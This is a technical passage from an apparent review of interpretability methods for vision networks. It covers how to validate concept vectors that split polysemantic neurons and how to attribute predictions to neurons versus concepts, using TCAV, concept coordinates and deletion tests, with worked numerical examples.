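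A low score is even harder to interpret, because the vector may be mixed, the right word may be missing from the list, or the simulator may not recognise the concept. If neuron 271 detects triangles, "dog" and "windmill" will predict it poorly, and "triangle" will help only if the simulator detects triangular ears. The standard score also uses one number per image, so it can't show whether the neuron responds in the right place. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* addresses this with a simulator that predicts a separate activation for each image token.

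Oikarinen and Weng recommend using different models to write the description and to simulate it, because otherwise the same error may affect both steps. Their two models were different sizes of SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, so they repeated the test with a simulator from another family. The descriptions written with SigLIP still did best. Bağcı and colleagues, who allow only one concept per unit, also used two sizes of one family (SigLIP 2), so shared errors may affect their scores. *LINE* (2026), a newer method for describing neurons, uses the original SigLIP simulator.

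### How far the scores agree

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tests whether different scores lead to the same conclusions about sparse autoencoders. The paper adapts a score from language-model research. It divides a unit's top images into a 4-by-4 grid and uses one model to caption each square. A language model then uses the captions and activations for five images to describe what the images have in common. Next, it predicts the unit's activations in ten other images from their captions. Five of these images activate the unit strongly and five are random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

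The researchers calculated both this score and the monosemanticity score that Pach and colleagues used for CLIP for 27 combinations of autoencoder, image encoder and dataset. The monosemanticity score measures the similarity of pairs of images. The two scores were not clearly related. The combination with the best language-model score (0.43) had one of the lowest similarity scores (0.001), while the one with the best similarity score (0.106) had a language-model score of only 0.16.

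This is a good reason not to rely on one score, but it doesn't show that the scores disagree about individual vectors, because each of the 27 values is an average over many units and also depends on the encoder and the dataset. Calculating the correlation across the units of a single autoencoder would be a more direct test.

Chiaburu and colleagues also asked 16 people to do the language model's task for two units, one for branches and one for water. The model's predictions were better on average (0.66 against 0.51 for branches, and 0.88 against 0.63 for water), even though it read only the captions while the participants saw the images. Across 14 images, the model's scores and the participants' correlated at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The interval is wide, and two units are too few to tell whether the score would rank a large set of units as people would.

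Their best control was to shuffle the captions among the squares. The average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe.

### Changing the vector and measuring the effect

The tests so far show what a vector responds to but not whether the network uses it. Colin and colleagues checked this by multiplying each activation by its gradient. By this measure, the directions in ResNet-50 mattered as much to the class scores as the matching neurons did, and those in VGG16 mattered slightly more. Removing the vector and running the rest of the network is a better test, because a gradient only estimates the effect of a small change.

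To remove a vector v of length 1 from an activation vector a, the researcher subtracts the projection:

a′ = a − (a · v)v.

If v represents apples, removing it should lower the scores for apple classes and hardly change those for sports classes, but overlap between the vectors makes this difficult. In the earlier three-neuron example, the apple vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0), the sports vector is (0.8, 0, 0.6), and a sports image produces activations of (4, 0, 3). Removing the apple vector changes these to (1.44, −1.92, 3). The projection onto the sports vector falls from 5 to 2.95, a loss of 41%, although the image contains no apples. The second activation is now negative, which can't normally happen after a ReLU, so the later layers receive an input unlike any they had in training.

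A side effect on sports may therefore mean only that the apple vector overlaps with the sports vector, not that the apple vector is mixed. Such overlap is expected when the same neuron has both roles. A researcher can reduce the problem by removing only the part of the apple vector at right angles to the sports vector, although this removes less of the apple signal.

The size of the change also needs a control. Activations usually have a small projection onto a random direction, so removing that projection has little effect. A fair comparison subtracts a random vector of the same length as (a · v)v. Graziani and colleagues included a random control when they zeroed weights in Inception V3. The caption experiment with DUNE measured both the removal of the target and the loss of other objects. Gupta and Kumar instead changed the image by swapping patches, which tests what activates a neuron,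 not how the neuron affects the output.

Oikarinen and Weng connect descriptions to the output with what they call ablation scoring. They replace a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and calculate

1 − Σ |L_pred − L| / Σ |L_mean − L|,

where L is the network's normal loss on an image, L_pred the loss with predicted activations, and L_mean the loss when the neuron always has its average activation. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The best descriptions in the last stage of ResNet-50 averaged only 0.07. A description can thus predict roughly when a neuron is active and still miss most of what matters to the output. The same calculation would work for a concept vector, with the projection in place of the activation.

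### How a method can score well without finding concepts

Some scores improve even when a split is meaningless. The simplest reason is that the vectors were tested on the same images used to compute them. An average is always similar to the images in it, as the cosine comparison for concept vectors showed. To avoid this, a researcher can take a neuron's top 200 images, cluster a random half to get the vectors, and assign each image in the other half to the nearest vector. The researcher then evaluates only the second half, using human judges or an embedding.

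Another problem arises when a method and the score used to evaluate it rely on the same representation. Bağcı and colleagues, for example, measure the coherence of activation clusters in the same layer the clusters come from. They deliberately used that layer's space so that the score would reward only distinctions the model itself makes. This aim is sensible, but a second score from an independent embedding is needed to show that the groups aren't just a result of the method. CLIP or DINOv2 can provide that embedding for a ResNet trained on ImageNet, but shapes such as triangles require controlled images.

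Using more clusters also reduces the distances within them, whatever the data. In the earlier example of images spread evenly along a line, two random images are 1/3 apart on average. K-means reduces the average distance within clusters to 1/6 with two clusters and 1/12 with four, while splitting the images at random into groups of the same sizes would leave the average at 1/3. Random splits are therefore a useful control for the number and size of the groups, but k-means gives much smaller distances than random splits even when the data contain no concepts. A stricter control is to run k-means on artificial data from a single cloud, which is the comparison that the Polysemanticity Index needed.

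Random directions have a similar limitation. Bau and colleagues' rotation test on AlexNet showed that neurons match human concepts better than random axes do, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that rotation significantly reduced this match in both networks it tested. But a random direction gives the neurons about as much positive as negative weight, while an average of ReLU activations has no negative entries, so almost any average of real images should do better. The average of a random group of the neuron's top images is a harder and more informative baseline. For subunits, the equivalent is a random division of the weights, as in the control for DUNE.

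Finally, the researcher should repeat the split with a new sample of images, because repeating it on the same data only tests the algorithm. Both versions of the split can then sort the same 100 test images into two groups. Two random sortings would agree on about 54 images after matching the groups as well as possible, so agreement has to be far above this to be meaningful.

#### When to reject a split

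These controls suggest the following rules:

| Check | Result that counts against the split |
|---|---|
| Held-out images | Images near different vectors are as similar as images near the same one |
| Random groups of the same sizes | Their vectors score as well as the real ones |
| Artificial data without groups | K-means separates it as clearly as the real data |
| Independent embedding | The separation disappears |
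| New sample of images | Agreement is close to chance |
| Descriptions | The same concept predicts both vectors equally well |
| Removal from the activations | Both vectors have the same effect on every class |

Researchers should discard a split that fails on held-out images or with a new sample, because it has no stable difference to explain. They should also discard one that does no better than random groups. If one concept predicts both vectors equally well, and removing either vector has the same effect, it makes sense to merge them. Failing a test with an independent embedding such as CLIP is weaker evidence against a split, because the network may separate images with similar CLIP embeddings. The researcher can then keep the split provisionally and test it with controlled images.

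Passing all these checks doesn't prove that the neuron was mixed. A neuron that only detects dogs could have stable, coherent and nameable clusters for dogs on grass and dogs indoors. The removal test may help, but someone has to decide whether the difference between the clusters is worth a separate concept. Running the procedure on neurons that seem to have one role, such as neuron 16, which responds to ellipses, also helps by showing how often it splits them.

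If a researcher tests a layer of 2,048 neurons and accepts any split that scores better than 95% of random ones, about 100 neurons will pass by chance. The researcher needs a stricter cutoff, or a second test on new images for the neurons that pass.

### How far to trust feature visualisations

Images made by an optimiser seem to offer an independent check, because they don't depend on which photographs are in the dataset. O'Mahony and colleagues used this check, generating round shapes for the apple vector and green areas for the sports vector.

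*Don't trust your eyes*, by Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), gives reasons to doubt feature visualisations. The team tested whether a visualisation activates a network in the same way as photographs of the same thing. They used the output neurons of InceptionV1 because each has a known class. In every layer, they measured how similar the activations for a class's visualisation were to those for photographs of that class. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

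The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and increased only in the last third. In the middle layers, the visualisation for "cat" was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of aeroplanes or pizza were. The visualisation activates the right output neuron, but apparently through a different path in the network than photographs do. An optimised image has unusual colours and textures, so some difference in the early layers is expected, but the difference extends into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects.

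The team also proved that a neuron's highest and lowest activations, and the images that produce them, don't determine its activations on other images. Without further assumptions, they don't even guarantee whether a new image will activate the neuron closer to its maximum or its minimum. The proof doesn't show that visualisations usually mislead in trained networks. Geirhos and colleagues also built networks in which the visualisations showed unrelated patterns while the networks processed photographs almost as before.

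Experiments with people support the same conclusion. Colin and colleagues describe two from 2021. In one, participants were better at predicting which inputs activate a neuron when they were shown photographs rather than synthetic images. In the other, participants predicted the effect of covering part of an image, and synthetic images helped them little more than photographs did.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm an explanation, and always together with images from a dataset. For example, the green areas in the image for the sports vector are a reason to test the vector on empty lawns and indoor basketball games. The faint cauliflower in the image for Hesse and colleagues' clock subunit is a reason to measure how that subunit responds to photographs of cauliflowers.

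The InceptionV1 test could also work for concept vectors. A researcher would run the visualisation of the apple vector through the network and compare its activations in the earlier layers with those for new photographs of apples and of sports. If its activations are no closer to those for apples than to those for sports, the visualisation shows something that can activate the vector, but it is poor evidence of what the vector detects in photographs.

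## Attributing a prediction to neurons and to concept vectors

Once a vector has passed these checks, researchers can use it to explain individual predictions. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a high score for "apple". A common explanation lists the neurons in one layer that contributed most to that score. If the list includes a neuron that responds to both apples and sports, as neuron 35 does, that neuron's contribution could come from either role. Researchers can use concept vectors to score each role separately, but these scores don't always add up to the prediction, and the error can be large enough to reverse the explanation.

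Researchers also use attribution to trace what made a single neuron activate. Dreyer and colleagues do this to obtain the contribution vectors that they cluster. The same formula works for explaining a class score and for tracing a neuron's activation, and Hesse and colleagues use it for both. Neurons and concept vectors are alternatives only when explaining a class score, because tracing always starts from a neuron.

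### Scores for neurons

Let y be the logit of a class, meaning its score before the network converts the scores into probabilities. The contribution of neuron k is its activation times the gradient of the logit,

rₖ = aₖ · ∂y/∂aₖ.

In the penultimate layer of many classifiers, including ResNet-50, the logit is a weighted sum of the pooled activations plus a bias:

y = Σₖ wₖaₖ + b.

The gradient is then wₖ, and the contributions and the bias add up exactly to the logit. Setting a neuron to zero would also lower the logit by that neuron's contribution. Neither property holds for the class probability, which also depends on the logits of all the other classes.

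### Scores for concept vectors

Kim and colleagues introduced a way to measure how strongly a class score depends on a concept, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Let v be a concept vector of length 1 and g the gradient of the logit with respect to the layer's activations. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is the derivative of the logit along v,

S(x) = g(x) · v.

It is positive if moving the activations of image x a little way along v would raise the logit. The TCAV score is the share of images of the class for which this happens:

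TCAV = |{x in X : S(x) > 0}| / |X|,

where X is the set of images of that class. For a vector with no consistent relation to the class, the score should average about 0.5 over repeated training runs, so the researchers test whether the scores differ significantly from 0.5. Kim and colleagues built their vectors from labelled examples, but the formulas work for any direction, including the average of a cluster.

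The TCAV score uses only the sign of the sensitivity, so it can't distinguish a strong influence from a weak one. It is even less informative in the penultimate layer, where the gradient is the same for every image and the score of any one vector is therefore either 0 or 1. Concepts with sensitivities of 0.001 and 10 both get a score of 1. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size of the sensitivity instead. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper about attacks on such explanations, describes a version that averages S(x) over the images the network assigns to the class.

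Sensitivity also doesn't depend on how much of the concept an image contains, so a network may be very sensitive to stripes in a picture that has none. To explain one prediction, a researcher has to multiply the sensitivity by some measure of how strongly the concept is present, and the choice of measure matters a great deal.

### Apples and a sports field

In the three-neuron example, an apple image produces activations of (4, 3, 0) and an image of a sports field produces (4, 0, 3). If the apple logit has weights of (0.5, 1, −1) and no bias, it equals 2 + 3 = 5 for the apple image and 2 − 3 = −1 for the sports field.

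Neuron 1, the mixed one, contributes +2 in both images. This score is correct, since removing the neuron would lower the apple logit by 2 in either image, but we can't tell from it whether the neuron responded to an apple or to a field.

The concept vectors are (0.8, 0.6, 0) for apples and (0.8, 0, 0.6) for sports. Their sensitivities are

0.8 · 0.5 + 0.6 · 1 = 1.0 for apples,

0.8 · 0.5 − 0.6 · 1 = −0.2 for sports.

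The sensitivities do separate the two roles. Strengthening the apple pattern raises the apple logit, and strengthening the sports pattern lowers it slightly.

Multiplying each sensitivity by the image's projection onto the vector can give scores that don't add up to the logit. The apple image has projections of 5 and 3.2, so its scores add up to 5 · 1.0 + 3.2 · (−0.2) = 4.36, but its logit is 5. The error is larger for the sports image, which has projections of 3.2 and 5. Its scores add up to 3.2 − 1 = 2.2, but its apple logit is −1. The apple vector has the largest score for this image, 3.2, even though the image contains no apples.

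The error arises because the vectors overlap. Both have a large weight on neuron 1, so every image that activates this neuron has a large projection onto both, and the calculation counts the shared part twice. Vectors from one mixed neuron are likely to overlap, since O'Mahony and colleagues average images that all activate that neuron strongly. Vectors from labelled examples can overlap too. Kim and colleagues observed that the vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular.

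#### Coordinates instead of projections

To avoid counting the shared part twice, a researcher can look for the combination of concept vectors that best reproduces the activation vector,

a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂,

and use the coordinates u₁ and u₂ instead of the projections p₁ and p₂. For two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of c, the solution is

u₁ = (p₁ − c·p₂) / (1 − c²),

and likewise for u₂ with the projections swapped. Here c is 0.64. The apple image has coordinates of 5 and 0, and the sports image has 0 and 5.

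| | Apple image | Sports image |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5 | −1 |
| Contributions of neurons 1, 2 and 3 | 2, 3, 0 | 2, 0, −3 |
| Projection times sensitivity, apple and sports vectors | 5, −0.64 (total 4.36) | 3.2, −1 (total 2.2) |
| Coordinate times sensitivity, apple and sports vectors | 5, 0 (total 5) | 0, −1 (total −1) |

With coordinates, both totals are exact, and each concept gets credit only in the image that shows it.

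In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) built a general account of concept importance on this idea. They write the activations as coordinates times concept vectors, feed the reconstruction through the rest of the network, and treat the coordinates as the inputs to explain. Any method that attributes a prediction to pixels can then attribute it to concepts. The derivative of the logit with respect to one coordinate is the sensitivity used in TCAV, and multiplying each derivative by its coordinate gives the contributions in the last row of the table.

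A concept can be necessary for reconstructing the activations but irrelevant to the class. For example, a layer may clearly represent the grass in a photograph of a St Bernard without using it to recognise the dog. Only the contribution takes into account both the concept's role in the reconstruction and its relevance to the class.

#### Dividing a neuron's score between its roles

The coordinates can also resolve the ambiguous +2 of neuron 1. The part of neuron k's contribution that comes through concept j is uⱼvⱼₖwₖ, where vⱼₖ is the concept vector's entry for that neuron. Consider an image with both an apple and a field, whose activations are (4, 1.5, 1.5). Its coordinates are 2.5 and 2.5, and its logit is 2:

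| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple vector | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Sports vector | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2 |

The bottom row shows the ordinary neuron scores, and the right-hand column shows the concept scores. Half of neuron 1's contribution comes from its apple role and half from its sports role.

The table also shows how individual neurons contribute to a concept's total, which the concept scores leave out. The sports pattern lowers the apple logit by 0.5 overall because neuron 1 raises it by 1 and neuron 3 lowers it by 1.5. If a network mistook sports fields for apples, the concept scores might show only that the sports total was unexpectedly high. The neuron scores would identify the connection from neuron 1 as the one pushing the logit in the wrong direction.

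### When the vectors don't cover the layer

The example works because each image is an exact combination of the two concept vectors. But a real layer has far more dimensions than a mixed neuron has roles. The two vectors for neuron 35 span a plane in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and most of what the layer represents lies outside that plane.

Suppose another image produces activations of (2.5, 5, 2). The best combination of the two vectors is again (4, 3, 0), with coordinates of 5 and 0. This leaves (−1.5, 2, 2), which is perpendicular to both vectors. The concepts contribute 5 to the logit and the leftover part contributes −0.75, so the logit is 4.25. An explanation based on concepts should therefore also report the leftover contribution, so that readers can tell how much the concepts omit.

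Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, worked out how large this gap can be. If the decoder and the rest of the network are linear (a constant term is allowed), the concept contributions add up exactly to the logit of the reconstructed activations. The only remaining error is the difference between this logit and the original one, and it can't exceed

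‖w‖ · ‖a − â‖,

the length of the class's weight vector times the length of the leftover part. In the example, this limit is 1.5 · 3.2 = 4.8, and the actual gap is 0.75.

The team tested this on a ResNet-50, using PCA, NMF, k-means and a sparse autoencoder with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. Before the final layer, the typical gap was about a quarter of the limit, because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the class score. They also fitted new prediction heads to the same concept codes, which reduced the error by at most about 9%. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from information that the codes lack, rather than from a poor prediction head.

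Reconstructions can miss a lot even when the directions come from a whole layer. When Fel and colleagues (2023) decomposed the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 for ten ImageNet classes, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA and 0.57 for NMF, where 0 is perfect. A few vectors from one neuron would presumably miss much more.

#### Perpendicular subspaces

An older remedy is to divide the whole layer into perpendicular parts, so that nothing overlaps and nothing is left over. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, assign each concept a subspace, which may have several dimensions. If the columns of Uₖ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span subspace k, its relevance is

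Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa) · (Uₖᵀc),

where c describes how the output responds to each activation. For activation times gradient, c is the gradient. Because the subspaces are perpendicular and together cover the layer, the relevances add up to a · c, the same total as for the neurons.

The method chooses the subspaces that are most relevant to the prediction, so it can leave out activity that varies a lot without affecting the class. In VGG16, the researchers divided the evidence for "basketball" into four parts, which they identified as the court, the players' clothes, their faces and the ball. They also traced each part back to the pixels, which gives a table like the one for neuron 1 but with pixels in place of neurons.

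Relevances can add up to the correct logit even when the individual values are wrong. Suppose one subspace is spanned by the apple vector and the other contains everything perpendicular to it. For the sports image, the apple subspace has a relevance of 3.2 and the other has −4.2. These add up to the correct logit of −1, but the apple subspace gets a large positive relevance in a picture without apples. The sports vector can't have its own subspace because it isn't perpendicular to the apple vector.

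A problem with coordinates is that a concept's contribution, unlike a neuron's, depends on which other concepts are on the list. In the same example, if a researcher had found only the apple vector, the best reconstruction of the sports image would use 3.2 of it, and "apple" would contribute +3.2. Adding the sports vector to the list reduces this contribution to 0.

#### Subunits and models built from concepts

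Subunits made by dividing a neuron's weights avoid the gap in a different way. They add up to the neuron, so their contributions add up to the neuron's contribution as long as the neuron is active. If neuron 1 consisted of an apple subunit with activation 3.5 and a sports subunit with activation 0.5, its score of +2 would divide into 1.75 and 0.25. No other concept affects these numbers. With Hesse and colleagues' version, the residual needs its own score, which the calculation subtracts.

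The division is exact, but it can give a positive score to a concept that is absent from the picture, as it does with the sports subunit in this example. The scores also cover only one neuron, so they don't measure everything that apples contributed to the prediction.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) closes the gap by changing the network. It places a sparse autoencoder inside the classifier, which then makes its prediction from the reconstruction instead of the original activations. The classifier uses B-cos layers, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs, with weights that depend on the image. The contributions of the concepts at any layer add up to the logit. For one image of a school bus, a concept for the colour yellow in an early layer accounts for 4.3% of the logit.

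These explanations are exact for the modified network, which the team describes as competitive on ImageNet. They don't explain an existing ResNet, so the method is an option only for someone who is still choosing a model.

### Earlier layers

Most of the exact results so far depend on the linear step from the penultimate layer to the logit. Earlier in the network, the effect of one neuron or concept depends on the others. Suppose two units both have an activation of 2, and the output is max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 3), which equals 1. Common attribution rules then disagree:

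| Rule | Score of each unit | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion: add the unit to an empty layer | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion: remove the unit from the full layer | 1 | 2 |
| Activation times gradient | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 1 |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from zero to the actual activations. Here the gradient is 0 for the first three quarters of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average is 0.25 and each unit gets 2 · 0.25 = 0.5. The total is correct, but the method must calculate the gradient many times.

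Replacing neurons with concept vectors doesn't solve this problem, since the table would be the same for either. Kůr and colleagues derived a limit on the extra error for networks whose gradients change gradually. When they tested it with a nonlinear decoder, the limit was roughly 100 to 1,000 times the actual error, too loose to be useful in practice.

The easiest layer for attribution may not suit the question being asked. Concepts in the penultimate layer are closest to the classes, and a contribution from the concept "apple" to the class "apple" explains little. Edges, colours and textures appear in earlier layers, where attribution scores are less reliable. Fel and colleagues compared the blocks of a ResNet-50 and found that estimates of concept importance became more faithful towards the end of the network.

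### Finding the role behind a neuron's score

A researcher explaining one image can sometimes resolve an ambiguous neuron without concept vectors. If neuron 1 contributed +2, the researcher can trace what activated it. If PURE assigns the image to the neuron's apple cluster, the +2 probably comes from its apple role.

A neuron's role can also be traced back to the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation normally adds up the relevance arriving from all the neurons in the layer above, so its heatmap mixes their roles. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced concept relevance propagation, which separates these roles by calculating the relevance R(x|θ), where θ specifies the hidden units through which relevance may pass. In one example, ordinary heatmaps all marked a bird's head as important.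 A separate heatmap for each neuron can show which part or pattern that neuron responded to.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues object that methods of this kind assume one concept per neuron. This is a serious problem when summarizing many images, because the contributions from apples and sports fields would be added into a single number. It matters less for a single picture. If the heatmap for neuron 1 covers the apple and not the grass, the neuron's role is fairly clear, although a picture with both an apple and grass may still leave some doubt.

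Concept scores are more useful for comparing many predictions. Fel and colleagues grouped the images of a class by each image's most important concept. For lemons, this was the texture of the peel in about 90% of the images. Another concept, a pile of round yellow objects, was much less reliable, since the network correctly classified only 40% of the images that depended on it. The same analysis suggests that the network mistook an orange for a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof for a lemon because of its wedge shape. The study didn't repeat the analysis with single neurons, so it doesn't show whether they would have revealed the same mistakes.

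### Concepts that matter because they are absent

Activation times gradient gives anything inactive a score of zero. In the apple image, neuron 3 has an activation of 0, so its score is 0. But its weight is −1, so the apple logit is high partly because the image shows no sports field. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes this omission as a general weakness of explanations based only on images of the predicted class.

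As a remedy, it describes calculating the attribution for one class on images of another. In the example, this would mean explaining the apple logit of a sports image, where neuron 3 contributes −3. Concept vectors have the same limitation and benefit from the same remedy. The sports vector contributes 0 to the apple logit on the apple image and −1 on the sports image. The neuron score shows a stronger effect because the concept score also includes the +2 from neuron 1.

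### Deletion and insertion tests

To test whether attribution scores identify what a prediction depends on, researchers use a deletion test. They remove the highest-scoring units one after another, and the class score should fall quickly if the ranking is good. In an insertion test, they start with all units removed and add them back, and the class score should rise quickly. Fel and colleagues adapted both tests to concepts by setting concept coordinates to zero or restoring them.

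In the penultimate layer, the best ranking for these tests sorts the concepts by coordinate times sensitivity, because removing concept i always lowers the logit by this product, regardless of which other concepts have been removed. Fel and colleagues proved that activation times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, a method based on random masking, all produce this ranking in that layer. The tests can therefore distinguish good attribution rules from bad ones mainly in earlier layers.

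*From What to How* (2025) applies such tests to sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP. It ranks each unit by how much it contributes to the similarity between an image and the name of its class. Gradient-based rules, such as activation times gradient and integrated gradients, did best overall on deletion and insertion. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that their exact contributions outperform approximate measures of concept importance. Both results help in choosing a rule for scoring concepts, but neither measures whether concepts explain a prediction better than neurons do.

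#### What a comparison would measure

*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two measures that would also work for comparing concepts with neurons. If y is the full logit, and the researcher either keeps only the k highest-scoring units or removes them, the measures are the averages over images of

sufficiency = (y − y_keep) / |y|,

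comprehensiveness = (y − y_remove) / |y|.

Sufficiency should be close to 0, since the chosen units alone should reproduce the logit. Comprehensiveness should be high, since removing those units should greatly reduce the logit.

For the apple image with k = 1, neuron 2 scores highest, contributing 3 of the 5. Its sufficiency is 0.4 and its comprehensiveness is 0.6. The apple vector seems much better, with the ideal sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 1.

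But the comparison isn't fair, because one vector can combine any number of neurons. For any image, a vector in the direction of the image's activations reproduces the logit exactly on its own. For the image with both an apple and a field, this vector mixes the two concepts and gets a sufficiency of 0. The pure apple vector gets −0.25, because it overshoots the logit. So a deletion or insertion test can favour a mixed vector over a single-concept one.

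A more informative test would measure how selective a deletion is. Removing neuron 1 lowers the apple logit by 2 in both images. Removing the apple coordinate lowers it by 5 in the apple image and doesn't change it in the sports image. If concept vectors separate a neuron's roles, deletions in real layers should show the same difference on new images. Deleting vectors built from random groups of the neuron's top images should not show it.

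#### The nearest available evidence

No one seems to have published an experiment that uses deletion, insertion or a similar method to compare attribution to the per-neuron vectors of O'Mahony and colleagues with attribution to the neurons themselves. Their study didn't use the vectors to explain predictions, so the case for doing so rests on the geometry in the examples above and on experiments with other kinds of units.

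The closest of these experiments is the caption test with DUNE. When Bağcı and colleagues used attribution to choose which units to change, changing subunits preserved far more of the other objects in the caption than changing the original neurons did. This is good evidence that attribution to subunits can be more selective. However, the team set the subunits to zero but pushed the neurons to strongly negative values, so the stronger intervention may explain some of the additional loss of other objects. A weaker one would probably have removed fewer of the targets.

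The test also took place in a transformer that supplies a language model with image information, and subunits are not concept vectors. In the human study by Colin and colleagues, the directions did come from the top images of single neurons in convolutional classifiers, and they mattered at least about as much to the class scores as the neurons did. That comparison suggests that the directions were relevant to the network as well as easier to understand, but it doesn't show that they explain individual predictions more accurately than the neurons do.

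### When attribution to neurons is enough

If a neuron has only one role, its score is already a score for that role, and a concept vector adds little. For example, neuron 16 responds to ellipses. A concept vector might represent ellipses across the layer more completely, but it would make the explanation less certain by replacing the neuron's exact contribution with a coordinate that depends on the other vectors in the list. So it makes sense to check whether the highest-scoring neurons are mixed before calculating vectors for any of them.

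Attribution to neurons is also better for changing the network's components. For example, deleting a neuron and all its weights makes the network smaller, while removing a concept vector leaves every neuron in place. A mixed neuron's score is useful here because it combines all the neuron's roles. If neuron 1 matters for both apples and sports, a researcher who looked only at its role in sports might delete it and damage the network's recognition of apples.
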